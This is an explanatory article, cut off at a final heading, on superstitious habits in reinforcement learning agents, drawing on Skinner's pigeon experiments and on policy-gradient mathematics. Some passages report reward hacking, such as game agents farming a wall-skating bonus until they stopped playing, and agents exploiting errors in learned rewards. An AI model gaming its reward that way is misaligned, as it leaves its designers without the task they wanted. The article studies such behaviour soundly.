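# Superstitious behaviour in agents trained on learned dense rewards

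## What a superstitious behaviour is, and what a learned dense reward is

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, a superstitious behaviour is a habit that the program picks up in training and keeps even though it doesn't help with the task. For example, a robot arm might learn to lift cups from a tray and put them in a box, succeeding nine times in ten by the end of training, but shake its wrist for half a second before every grasp. Nobody programmed the shake, and it has no apparent purpose.

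The term comes from animal psychology. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner applied it to hungry birds that developed odd, repeated movements while a hopper fed them on a timer, whatever they did. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) describes similar behaviour in a game-playing agent that earned a delayed payout by investing with a banker. After investing, the agent always ran to the same spot in the level and waited there for its money. When the researchers repeated the training, the new agent ran to a different spot and waited there.

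### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The arm and its control program form an agent, and everything they act on (the tray, the cups, the box) is the environment. Time is divided into steps, say ten a second. At each step the agent receives a state, here the camera image and the joint angles, and picks an action, here a command to the motors. It picks actions according to its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s.

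After each step a reward arrives, which is simply a number and is often zero. Training aims to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, and later rewards usually count for less in it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step k as

Gₖ = rₖ + γ rₖ₊₁ + γ² rₖ₊₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Discounting bears directly on the shake. Suppose the arm's only reward is 1 for a boxed cup. With γ at 0.99, a shake of five steps multiplies the return by 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, so the habit costs some 5 per cent. With γ at 1 it costs nothing, and the return gives no reason to drop it. Murphy makes the same point with an agent in a short corridor. When γ is 1, stepping away from the goal is worth as much as stepping towards it, because the agent can always get there eventually; when γ is 0.9,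 the shortest path wins.

Training changes the policy's parameters, which go by the letter θ. In a basic algorithm called REINFORCE the agent plays out a whole episode and then, for each action it took, makes the adjustment

θ ← θ + η γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action aₖ becomes more probable in state sₖ. Gₖ is the return that followed the action, η is a small step size, and γᵏ⁻¹ gives later steps of the episode less weight. The update raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it, and lowers it if the return was negative.

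The formula doesn't measure whether the action caused the reward. When the arm reaches for a cup, shakes, grips the cup and puts it in a box, the success raises the probability of the reach, the shake and the grip alike. Deciding which earlier actions a reward should strengthen is called credit assignment, and REINFORCE handles it only by averaging over episodes. If the arm succeeds just as often when it holds still instead of shaking, those successes raise the probability of holding still, and the two effects cancel on average. They may not cancel over a finite number of episodes, and Murphy notes that REINFORCE's estimates can vary a great deal.

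### Sparse, dense and learned rewards

A reward of 1 for a boxed cup and 0 at every other step is sparse. It is hard to misread, but it is also hard to learn from, because an untrained arm may move for a very long time without boxing anything, and until it does there is no rewarded behaviour to strengthen. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common remedy, scoring every state by its distance from the goal so that the score improves as the gripper nears the cup. A reward like this, given at most or all steps, is dense. Designers often add a dense term, called a shaping reward, to the sparse one to speed up learning. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, connect the idea of shaping with Skinner's psychology.

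Shaping has a known hazard: it can change which policy is best. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. (One restricted form, potential-based shaping, avoids this in theory.)

Distance to a cup is easy to write down as a reward, but much of what people want from machines is not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it is unclear how to construct a reward. Designers can instead train a model on data and use its scores as the reward, called the learned reward. The true reward measures what the designers want done, whether or not anyone can compute it.

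A learned reward need not be dense. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way of training chatbots from human preferences, in which the learned model scores a completed answer. A single score at the end is sparse in Murphy's terms. Rewards that are both learned and dense have four main sources.

The oldest of the four is the preference model summed over steps. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network gave every step in a clip a reward, and training adjusted the network so that the clip with the larger sum would be the likelier winner. If the sums are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that people prefer clip 1 is

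exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

so that sums of 2 and 1 give about 73 per cent. The network's scores for single steps then trained the policy. People had judged clips, however, and never steps. A total of 2 fits their verdict equally well if the network puts all of it on the grip or leaves a share on the shake that came just before. Only further clips, in which shaking and gripping come apart, can settle the division. Some later models, which Yu and colleagues survey, give certain steps more weight in the sum, so that critical moments count for more. The general worry remains: *VaDar* (2026) warns that learning such a reward well can take a large dataset, and that agents may exploit its errors instead of completing the task.

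Process reward models score the written reasoning of language models step by step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical model as one that reads the problem and the solution so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Its training labels may come from people who check each step, or from software. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic method in which a second model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. For the arm, this would mean restarting it 40 times from just after the shake and counting how often it boxes the cup. If 36 attempts succeed, the shake gets a label of 0.9, even if just as many would have succeeded from the moment before it. An idle step can score well in this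 way because the label measures how promising the position is.

For robots, dense scores increasingly come from vision-language models, which are networks trained on images or video together with text. Such a model can compare the camera's view with an instruction ("put the cup in the box") and return a number for how well the two match or how far along the task is. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 114 methods for judging robots with models of this kind and test 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select and filter them. The step-by-step scores did worse, following the progression of the attempt more closely than the state of the task. The training labels may be part of the reason. Many of these models learn from successful demonstrations, where progress rises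 with time, and the labels use elapsed time as a measure of progress. A model with this fault would raise the arm's score during the shake merely because half a second had passed.

Return redistribution spreads the final reward over the steps that led to it. One way is to predict the outcome after every step and reward each step by the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.3 when the arm reaches the cup, still 0.3 after the shake, 0.8 once the gripper closes and 1.0 when the cup is in the box. The shake then gets a reward of 0, the grip 0.5 and the move to the box 0.2, which add up to the total rise from 0.3 to 1.0. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes a similar method for language models, in which a step's reward is how much it raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome. An idle step should get no reward if the predictor is right. But if the predictor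 has learned from recordings in which the arms that shook were mostly the well-trained ones, its estimate may rise from 0.3 to 0.4 during the shake, which then gets a reward of 0.1.

### The strict and the broad sense

An experimenter can find out whether the arm's shake is superstitious by suppressing it, but not just by watching the arm. The test is to lock the wrist for the half-second before each grasp, change nothing else, run a few hundred episodes, and compare the total true reward and total learned reward with their values before the change.

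If removing the shake changes neither the total true reward nor the total learned reward, the shake is superstitious in the strict sense, meaning a learned behaviour that persists although it affects neither reward. If the true reward stays the same and the learned reward drops, the shake was increasing the learned reward. It is then superstitious only in the broad sense, which covers any learned behaviour that doesn't help with the true task, whether or not it increases the learned reward. If the true reward falls, the shake may have been helping with the task, perhaps by nudging the cup into a position where the gripper could hold it.

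That last result is ambiguous, because the policy may have come to depend on the habit. If the arm has only ever closed its gripper from the joint angles that a shake leaves it in, blocking the shake may leave it frozen above the cup, even though another arm could do the job without shaking. Some further training with the wrist locked shows whether the task requires the shake or the policy has only come to depend on it. Locking the wrist but keeping the half-second pause tests the movement alone, while removing the pause as well tests the movement and the delay together. Any delay slightly reduces the discounted return, so exact neutrality will be rare. In practice, the strict sense has to mean a difference too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs.

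The 2019 game agent seems to have been superstitious in the strict sense. It had to invest with the banker to get a payout. Where it waited seems not to have mattered, because a second round of training led to a different waiting place. The direct test would be to hold the agent somewhere else and see whether the money still came.

Reward hacking is related to superstition, and one team of game developers encountered both. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents for a team sports game in which they received a reward of 2 for each point scored. The developers tried adding a small reward, never more than 0.003 at a time, for skating on the wall. The agents learned to collect it and stopped playing the game. This is reward hacking because the agents increased the reward their designers specified but failed to do what the designers wanted. It is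 not superstition in the strict sense, because the agents would have received less of the specified reward without the wall skating. The developers used the word "superstition" for a different problem. Every player on a team received the team's reward, so an agent could be rewarded for events it had no part in. They addressed this by averaging each update over a larger batch of experience.

The broad sense of superstitious behaviour overlaps with reward hacking. An arm that shakes because shaking increases its learned reward, but still boxes its cups, fits both descriptions. When the rewarded behaviour displaces the task, as the wall skating did, reward hacking is the more useful name.

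Superstitious behaviour differs from ordinary inefficiency, random fumbling and goal misgeneralisation. An arm that reaches for the cup in a wide curve is merely inefficient, because it must reach the cup to lift it but could take a shorter path, whereas the shake plays no part in lifting the cup. Random fumbling by a half-trained arm varies from one attempt to the next, so no habit has formed. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal once conditions change.

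### Three explanations of the shake

One explanation is that the wrist happened to shake shortly before some successful grasps early in training, and the update strengthened the shake along with the grasp. This is called accidental reinforcement. Another is that the shake was part of the arm's prior repertoire, the behaviours it already tended to produce before this training began, perhaps because it had first learned by imitating a person with an unsteady hand. The remaining explanation is that the learned reward gives higher scores when the arm shakes, so training strengthened the shake because it raised the score.

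Suppressing the shake partly separates these explanations. If the shake earns learned reward, the total learned reward should fall when the shake stops. If the shake comes from coincidence or prior repertoire, the total should stay the same, and telling those two apart requires examining the arm's history. The explanations can also overlap, since a movement could begin as imitation and survive because a faulty reward model scored it highly.

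The ideas of coincidence and prior repertoire come from the study of animals, and there is some basis for applying them to machines. *The New Associationism* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning as the part of machine learning closest to operant conditioning, the process by which consequences shape what an animal does. Animal experiments are therefore a good source of hypotheses, and of tests such as stopping the food and counting how long the habit lasts, but they prove nothing about machines. Psychologists have to infer a pigeon's learning rule from its behaviour, whereas the arm's is a line of algebra that anyone can read, change and run again. The rewards differ too. Skinner's birds typically got food every fifteen seconds from a hopper on a timer, while the arm gets ten scores a second from a network that learned them from data. The network can score behaviour wrongly, and the hopper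 had no equivalent error.

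## Skinner's pigeons and the case for accidental reinforcement

The food hopper did not score the behaviour of Skinner's pigeons, so scoring errors cannot explain their habits. Either food happened to arrive just after certain actions and reinforced them, or the actions were already part of the birds' repertoire. Skinner argued that the habits came from coincidence.

Skinner's argument depends on separating two relations between a behaviour and a reward that usually occur together. Contiguity is closeness in time, and contingency is the difference the behaviour makes to the probability of reward. When a rat presses a lever for food, both are present, since the food comes right after the press and would not have come without it. Under a response-independent schedule, food arrives by the clock, so no behaviour affects whether it comes. But the bird is always doing something when the hopper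 appears, so some behaviour is always contiguous with the food. Skinner held that conditioning depends on timing alone. If he was right, food delivered by the clock should strengthen whatever movement it happens to follow, just as it would if an experimenter had deliberately rewarded that movement.

### Eight birds and a clock

Skinner reduced each of eight pigeons to 75 per cent of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A timer swung the food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird circled anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side,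 and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The other two birds formed no clear habit. The birds had shown none of these movements to any noticeable degree while getting used to the cage, before the regular feeding began.

Skinner explained the habits as a feedback loop. A bird happens to be turning when the food hopper appears, and the food makes it turn more often. The bird is then more likely to be turning at the next delivery, which would strengthen the habit further. Suppose the bird spends a tenth of its time turning. The first delivery has a one-in-ten chance of coinciding with a turn. If it does, and the bird then turns three tenths of the time, the second delivery has a three-in-ten chance. Unrewarded turns between deliveries weaken the habit, so it grows only if the coincidences strengthen it more. Since the outcome depends on what each bird was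 doing at the first few deliveries, different birds should develop different habits, as they did.

Pigeons tend to behave in a similar sequence after eating, so a clock set to 15 seconds in effect rewards the few things that a pigeon is likely to be doing 15 seconds after a meal, and Skinner did not claim that the coincidences between behaviour and food were completely random. He also separated how a habit starts from why it persists. His example was a bowler who keeps twisting his arm after releasing the ball. The twist comes from movements that do steer a ball, but Skinner asked why the bowler keeps doing it. A habit could therefore start from existing behaviour and persist because of coincidence.

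The loop implies that short intervals should work best. Skinner asked readers to imagine a hundred photographs of the bird, each taken two seconds after the hopper withdraws. Nearly all would show it near the hopper. Photographs taken after ten seconds would show it doing many things in many parts of the cage. So a quick second delivery is likely to follow the same movement as the first, and it leaves less time for unrewarded repetitions. Fifteen-second intervals proved very effective, and one-minute intervals much less so.

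Once a habit was strong, however, Skinner could lengthen the interval, in one case to two minutes, and the bird kept responding at a high rate with no sign of weakening. The loop can explain this, because a bird that spends most of its time on one movement will probably be making it when food arrives, even after a long wait. *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, a master's thesis (Cuellar, 1972), describes a similar result from C. B. Ferster. Ferster put a short delay between a response and its reward and gradually extended it to 60 seconds, with no visible drop in the response rate. He reasoned that during the short delays the animal kept doing the same thing just before the food came, and that this became a habit strong enough to survive the longer delays.

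### The bird that hopped

Skinner's most detailed evidence comes from one pigeon that he fed once a minute for many hours. Its habit began as a sharp movement of the head to the left. The movement grew more energetic until the whole body turned with it, and eventually the bird was hopping from its right foot to its left. This drift makes sense if the food reinforced the habit only by coincidence. A bird that must peck a disc for food gets none when its peck strays too far, but Skinner fed this bird on schedule however its movement changed.

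Skinner then placed the bird on a pressure-sensitive drum that registered each step. The record looked like that of a pigeon working for food on a timed schedule. The bird did nothing for 10 to 20 seconds after eating, then hopped rapidly until the next delivery. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird made more than 10,000 further responses before it almost stopped hopping. At the pace of the birds on the 15-second clock, that many responses would take seven or eight hours. Most of this bird's hops had gone unrewarded even while the clock was running, so an unrewarded hop was nothing unusual.

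Skinner then restarted the clock. The first food delivery had a slight effect and the second a greater one, and the hopping climbed smoothly back to its old rate. He extinguished it again and restarted the clock, but this time the bird began walking about the cage and never resumed hopping. This is perhaps his best evidence for coincidence, since the habit changed while the bird, the cage and the schedule stayed the same. Similarly, the game-playing agent waited for its money in a different place after retraining. But Skinner's result happened once, in one bird, and that bird had returned to its old habit after the first extinction.

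Much of this rests on informal observation. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that the 1948 paper contains only one piece of quantitative data, a cumulative record of one bird's steps. That record shows the hopping return after the first extinction, and the count of 10,000 responses came from the same apparatus. Skinner observed the six habits, the drift and the change from hopping to walking by eye. The drum could not have distinguished hopping from walking, because a walking bird presumably sets it off too. Skinner gave no figures for his comparison of 15-second and one-minute intervals, and the hundred photographs were a thought experiment.

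In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, Skinner says he is "quite sure" of the finding. He recalls repeating the experiment many times, often in front of an audience, giving the pigeon food every twenty seconds and seeing it develop a ritual whose form he could not predict. Later researchers systematically recorded many movements and found that the birds behaved much more alike than Skinner had thought.

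Other experimenters tested the loop by choosing the habit themselves. Cuellar recounts how Herrnstein and Morse trained a pigeon to peck a lit disc for food that became available every 11 seconds. After nine sessions, they delivered the food every 11 seconds whether or not the pigeon pecked. Over 21 daily sessions, the pecking declined slightly but remained substantial. In later experiments, three earned rewards were enough to start such a habit, and in one case a single reward was. This fits Skinner's claim in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, published in American Scientist, that one delivery of food right after a response raises its rate. Ingvarsson and Fernandez, however, regard lasting maintenance as rare. In many experiments of this design, pecking fell once food no longer depended on it, often almost to nothing. Coincidence may therefore be able to sustain a habit, but not reliably.

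### A light that meant nothing

Morse and Skinner extended the idea in 1957 from useless movements to irrelevant signals. In the procedure Cuellar describes, a pigeon pecked an orange disc on a variable-interval schedule, in which the first peck after an unpredictable wait, averaging 30 minutes, produced food. Once an hour the disc turned blue for four minutes. The blue light had no connection with the food schedule, but it came to control the pecking. In some cases the rate fell to a low level whenever the disc was blue, which Morse and Skinner called a negative superstition. In others the rate was consistently higher under blue than under orange, which they called a "positive sensory superstition" (reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*, 2024).

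At one meal per 30 minutes on average, only about one four-minute blue period in eight would contain any food. A bird might go through a dozen blue periods without eating, or eat in two of the first three. Either run could easily give it a false impression of what blue meant, which its own pecking rate could then reinforce. A bird that pecks faster under blue is more likely to collect a meal that falls due in that period, while a bird that has almost stopped will tend to collect it after the disc turns orange again.

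Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons, a richer schedule (food about once a minute) and a red light lasting 30 seconds or a minute. Each bird pecked faster under red at some stage and slower at another. One settled into a stable pattern, and the other kept alternating. Cuellar attributed the faster pecking to periods when food happened to come often while the light was on. He thought the slower pecking began as the birds' first reaction to the light and was then kept going by chance rewards. Like Skinner's example of the bowler, this second explanation combines existing behaviour with coincidence. Ingvarsson and Fernandez offer a rival explanation for experiments with coloured lights. They note that a light that comes before food can make pigeons peck at it even when pecking earns them nothing.

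The equivalent for the robot arm would be a shake that appears only when a red cup is on the tray, because several early successes happened to involve red cups. An engineer who tested the arm only with blue cups would miss the shake.

### An idle press before a rewarded one

Unlike the pigeons, which got food whatever they did, the arm must grasp the cup to earn its reward, and it shakes just before the grasp. *Experimental Control of Superstitious Responding in Humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963) studied this arrangement with college students, who had two buttons. Presses on the first earned points on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, and presses on the second never earned anything. Many students kept pressing the second button. A press on it often came shortly before a rewarded press on the first, so the reward followed both. Most of the students also came to believe that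 the first button earned points only after a certain number of presses on the second.

Cuellar reports that one of Ferster and Skinner's pigeons pecked the panel beside the disc before pecking the disc. This habit lowered the bird's overall rate of responding and persisted for a considerable time.

Catania and Cutts then introduced a changeover delay. After a student switched from the second button to the first, a set time had to pass before a press could earn a point, so a press on the second button could no longer come right before a reward. Useless pressing on the second button then decreased or stopped. This is stronger evidence than most of what Skinner offered in 1948, because the experimenters changed the timing and the habit changed with it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that calling the habit superstitious presumes that reward had strengthened it, when pressing one button for points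 might just encourage people to press similar buttons. That would not by itself explain why the delay reduced the pressing.

Besides breaking up the coincidence, the delay made students wait longer for points whenever they visited the second button, which may be partly why they stopped. Without the delay, a brief visit held them up very little, because on a variable-interval schedule a point that has come due stays available until the next press on the first button. Some students who had the delay from the start still developed complex superstitions, presumably longer sequences of presses that could outlast the delay and still end in a point.

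### Superstition in simulated networks

In *Superstition in Artificial Neural Networks* (Mexican Journal of Behavior Analysis, 2000), José Burgos simulated the effect in networks whose learning rule is known exactly. He defined superstition as a lasting change in a behaviour on which the reward does not depend, and looked for it in small networks that had already reproduced ordinary conditioning.

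Burgos (2015), in *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*, sets out a later version of the model. Signals pass from input units, which stand for things like the sight of the cage, through two middle layers to output units, which stand for movements. Every unit has an activity between 0 and 1, and every adjustable connection has a weight between 0 and 1. One further unit, D, is modelled on the brain's dopamine cells and switches on fully whenever food arrives. Learning depends on how much its activity a has changed since the previous moment:

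dₜ = a(D, t) − a(D, t−1)

If D was 0.02 and food raises it to 1, then d is 0.98. When d exceeds a small threshold, the weights of connections between active units increase, and they increase more when d is larger. Otherwise they tend to decrease. The signal is diffuse, so the same d reaches all the connections leading to the outputs. The weight changes do not depend on whether a movement produced the food. After enough pairings, the sight of the cage can itself activate D, so d is sometimes positive without food and learning continues for a while.

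In the first two simulations, Burgos connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. Reward changed the outputs even though it did not depend on them, but it strengthened the network's whole repertoire, as if a pigeon had begun to turn, toss its head and brush the floor all at once. A third network, with some of the connections missing, developed a more specific superstition, probably because a diffuse signal strengthens every active pathway, so habits can differ only if their pathways differ. Burgos suggested that inhibitory connections, which would let one response suppress another, might have a similar effect.

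These simulations show that a contiguity rule is enough to produce superstition in a network, but not that pigeons learn this way. They also identify an unstated assumption in Skinner's loop, that movements must compete for one habit to become dominant. A bird's movements compete because it cannot circle the cage and swing its head into a corner at the same time. In a policy that picks from a fixed list of actions, the actions compete because their probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest.

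## How a learning algorithm can fix a chance behaviour in place

A policy with two actions and one adjustable number is enough to show how competition between actions can turn a coincidence into a habit. Suppose that before each grasp the robot arm either shakes its wrist or holds still. The grasp succeeds either way, so both choices earn a reward of 1. The probability of shaking, p, depends on a single parameter θ through the sigmoid function:

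p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, the arm shakes half the time. As θ rises, p approaches 1, and as θ falls, p approaches 0.

### Three shakes in a row

After each episode, REINFORCE moves θ by the step size times the reward times the slope of log π. That slope is 1 − p after a shake and −p after holding still. With a reward of 1 and no baseline, the two possible updates are

shake: θ ← θ + η(1 − p)

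hold still: θ ← θ − ηp

With η at 0.5 and θ starting at 0, a chance shake of the arm raises θ to 0.25 and p to 0.56. A second shake raises p to 0.62 and a third to 0.66. Each shake makes the next more likely, which is Skinner's loop in its simplest form. Three shakes in a row therefore have a 17 per cent chance, compared with 12.5 per cent for three heads from a fair coin.

On average, though, the updates don't favour shaking. The arm shakes with probability p and holds still with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in θ is

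p × η(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ηp = 0

At p = 0.66, another shake would add 0.17 to θ and holding still would subtract 0.33, but a shake is about twice as likely, so the expected change in θ is zero. After the three shakes, θ therefore keeps changing at random, with no average tendency to move further from 0 or back towards it.

The typical size of a step (its standard deviation) is η√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.05 when p is 0.99. Once p has drifted close to 0 or 1, it therefore tends to stay there for a long time. At p = 0.99 the arm holds still about once in a hundred episodes, and when it does, p drops only to 0.984. Late in training, the arm would probably be shaking almost always or almost never. Even after 1,000 consecutive shakes, though, it would have about a 1 in 500 chance of holding still in the next episode. This chance falls only in inverse proportion to the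 number of shakes, so the arm is certain to hold still again eventually.

Natural policy gradient, a variant of the algorithm, rescales each update to allow for how strongly θ affects the policy at its current setting. In this example it divides the update by p(1 − p), so a shake adds η/p to θ and holding still subtracts η/(1 − p). The expected change is still zero, but a shake now adds at least η even when p is close to 1. With a step size of 0.5, three shakes take p from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91. The chance of holding still shrinks exponentially with each further shake, so the arm may never hold still again. There is about a 24 per cent chance that the arm shakes in every episode for ever, and the same chance that it never shakes at all, so nearly half of all runs would keep the action that came first and never try the other. If the arm does hold still when p is 0.99, θ falls by 50,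 and the arm becomes practically certain to hold still from then on.

An algorithm can prevent this by subtracting a reference value, called a baseline, from the reward before each update. With a baseline of 1, every reward in the example becomes 0, so the updates leave p unchanged. When rewards vary, a baseline cancels them only partly. If the grasp succeeds nine times in ten whether or not the arm shakes, a baseline of 0.9 turns a success into +0.1 and a failure into −0.9. The expected change is still zero and θ still wanders, but in steps about a third as large as without the baseline. Purely random rewards, which researchers have also tried on language models, would make θ wander in the same way.

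GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses models that are rewarded for giving the majority answer. When all the answers in a group agree, GRPO makes no update, whereas REINFORCE makes the shared answer even more likely. GRPO loses this protection when the rewards differ. If seven answers out of eight are rewarded, each of the seven gets +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. The update then makes any quirk of that one answer less likely, even if the quirk had nothing to do with the failure.

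### A bonus for shaking

Now suppose the learned reward scores a shake slightly too high, at 1 + d instead of 1. Under REINFORCE the expected change in θ becomes

p × η(1 − p)(1 + d) − (1 − p) × ηp = η p(1 − p) d

so the game is no longer fair. *Small steps no more* (2025) derives the same expression for any two actions, with the difference between their average rewards in place of d. A baseline doesn't remove this pull, because subtracting the same number from both rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged.

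Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, compare this kind of learning to evolution. They study a policy that chooses between two actions and learns by natural policy gradient in small steps. Their equation for p, the probability of choosing one of the actions, has a term that acts like natural selection and another that acts like random genetic drift. The selection term is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, so when the rewards are equal, it is zero and only drift remains. A chance habit therefore resembles a neutral gene that spreads through a small population by luck, while a habit that increases the learned reward resembles a gene that selection favours.

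Whether the bonus or chance dominates depends on the step size η. For a policy near p = 0.5 with η = 0.5, a bonus of 0.1 moves θ by 0.0125 per update on average, while chance typically moves it by 0.25. The effect of the bonus grows in proportion to the number of updates and the effect of chance only with its square root, so the two become equal after about 400 updates. Long before then, chance will have moved θ far to one side. With η = 0.05, both effects are ten times smaller and still become equal after about 400 updates, but by then each has moved θ by only about 0.5. The policy is still near the middle, so the bonus can determine which way it moves.

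Repeating training with many random seeds is therefore a useful way to test whether chance or a biased reward caused the habit. If the reward is neutral and training starts from p = 0.5, about half the runs should end up favouring the shake and half favouring stillness. If the learned reward favours the shake and the steps are small, nearly all the runs should end up shaking.

The test can mislead if every run starts with a policy that already shakes nine times in ten, because most runs will then keep shaking for a long time even if the reward doesn't favour it. The prediction also assumes that all runs share one reward model. If each run trains its own, as may happen when people supply preferences while the agent learns, the bias, and therefore the habits, can also vary between runs.

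### Settling on a worse action

Both choices in the example earn the same true reward, but chance can also fix a worse action in place. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues trained a policy with two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, using natural policy gradient and a baseline of −1. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, the policy settled on the action that earned nothing in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of the runs.

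Subtracting a baseline of −1 from rewards of 1 and 0 gives 2 and 1. Both are positive, so each update made whichever action the policy had just taken more likely. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most rewards negative, so most updates make the latest action less likely. This may slow learning, but the policy is less likely to get stuck. In their two-action problem, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the policy from getting stuck on the worse action, because updates after either action then favour the better one.

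Researchers had mostly valued baselines for making updates less noisy. To isolate other effects, Chung and colleagues compared pairs of baselines that produce equally noisy updates, one higher and one lower, on a problem with three actions. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all runs with the higher one found the best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports this with a proof that natural policy gradient reaches the best action if the baseline is the policy's current average reward and the learning rate is suitably controlled. This works because the baseline makes the updates less aggressive, even though they can still be arbitrarily noisy.

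The zero point of a learned reward can be arbitrary. A preference model like that of Christiano and colleagues uses the difference between two clips' total scores to predict which one a person will prefer, so adding 1 to every step's score changes no prediction if the clips are equally long. The human judgements therefore can't determine whether an idle step should score +1, 0 or −1. Process reward models usually give scores between 0 and 1, which are never negative. Unless the designers recentre such scores or subtract a baseline, an algorithm may strengthen nearly everything the agent does early in training, whether or not it is useful.

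*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) works out when a policy can escape an inferior action, using a measure called the committal rate. Suppose the agent takes the same action at every step. The probability of taking any other action then shrinks, and the committal rate is the largest power α for which it shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α after t steps. If the rate is above 1 for some inferior action, there is a real chance that the policy will take inferior actions for ever. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate, because the alternatives become exponentially rare. Plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, which is just slow enough for the alternatives to keep coming up. Mei and colleagues add that PPO and other popular algorithms derive from natural policy gradient, which they suggest is one reason the same algorithm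 can do well with one random seed and badly with another.

*Small steps no more* proves that plain policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even when rewards are noisy, but this can take a very long time. In simulations with four actions, all ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. At the extreme rates of 100 and 1,000, one run in ten and three in ten, respectively, were still far from the best action after a million steps. Chung and colleagues also saw plain policy gradient get stuck near a worse action when the baseline was negative, although they too had proved that it would converge.

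The proof in *Small steps no more* assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, and it leaves ties as an open question. A strict superstition is a tie, as when shaking and holding still earn the same average reward. Both actions are then best, so a guarantee of reaching a best action does not imply that the shaking will disappear.

In practice, agents do tend to favour one of two equally good actions. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, trained REINFORCE agents to walk across a small grid to a goal, where two moves are often equally good. His measure of imbalance between such moves would average 0.5 if every split were equally likely, and his agents scored between 0.70 and 0.81. When he added an entropy term, which rewards an agent for varying its actions, the scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. An entropy term would also pull the arm's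 p back towards 0.5, so the arm would lose its fixed habit but still shake about half the time.

### How bystander actions get credit

The two-action policy makes one choice per episode, while a real robot arm makes hundreds. REINFORCE gives an idle shake before a successful grasp nearly as much credit as the grasp itself, much like the idle button presses by students in Catania and Cutts's experiment.

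Many algorithms limit how far back credit can reach by using eligibility traces. A trace is a fading record of recent actions. At each step the algorithm updates the trace e and then the policy:

e ← γλe + ∇ log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + ηδe

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the trace fades. The prediction error δ measures how much better things turned out than the agent's value estimate predicted. When something unexpectedly good happens, every action still in the trace becomes more likely, in proportion to how recent it is.

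Suppose the shake ends eight steps before the reward. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, the trace shrinks by a factor of 0.891 per step, so the end of the shake still gets 40 per cent of full credit. With λ at 0.5, it gets less than half of one per cent. A shorter trace gives less credit to distant coincidences, but also to early actions that really did help. No setting of λ can distinguish a shake from a useful movement made at the same moment, because the trace depends only on when an action happened.

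The prediction error limits the problem once training is under way. When the agent has learned to expect a successful grasp, the success produces little error, so irrelevant behaviour that preceded it gets little credit. Early in training, the agent's estimates are still inaccurate, so each success produces a large error and strengthens everything that came shortly before it. Coincidences should therefore have the most effect at that stage.

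A dense reward can reduce bystander credit or increase it, and it helps most when the algorithm limits credit to recent actions. If the arm gets a reward as soon as its gripper closes on the cup, the designers can use a low discount factor (γ) or a short trace, so that only the last few actions share the credit. But when every step is rewarded, even an idle action is soon followed by a reward. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and at each step the score varies at random by about 1 for reasons unrelated to the shake. The return that follows a shake at the start then varies by about 10 for those reasons if γ is 1, but by only about 2.3 if γ is 0.9.

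Random errors in a dense reward partly cancel when the scores are summed, but consistent errors add up. If a reward model overrates each step of the shake by 0.02, a five-step shake receives 0.1 too much reward. An error too small to notice in any one score can therefore keep reinforcing the shake.

### Larger batches

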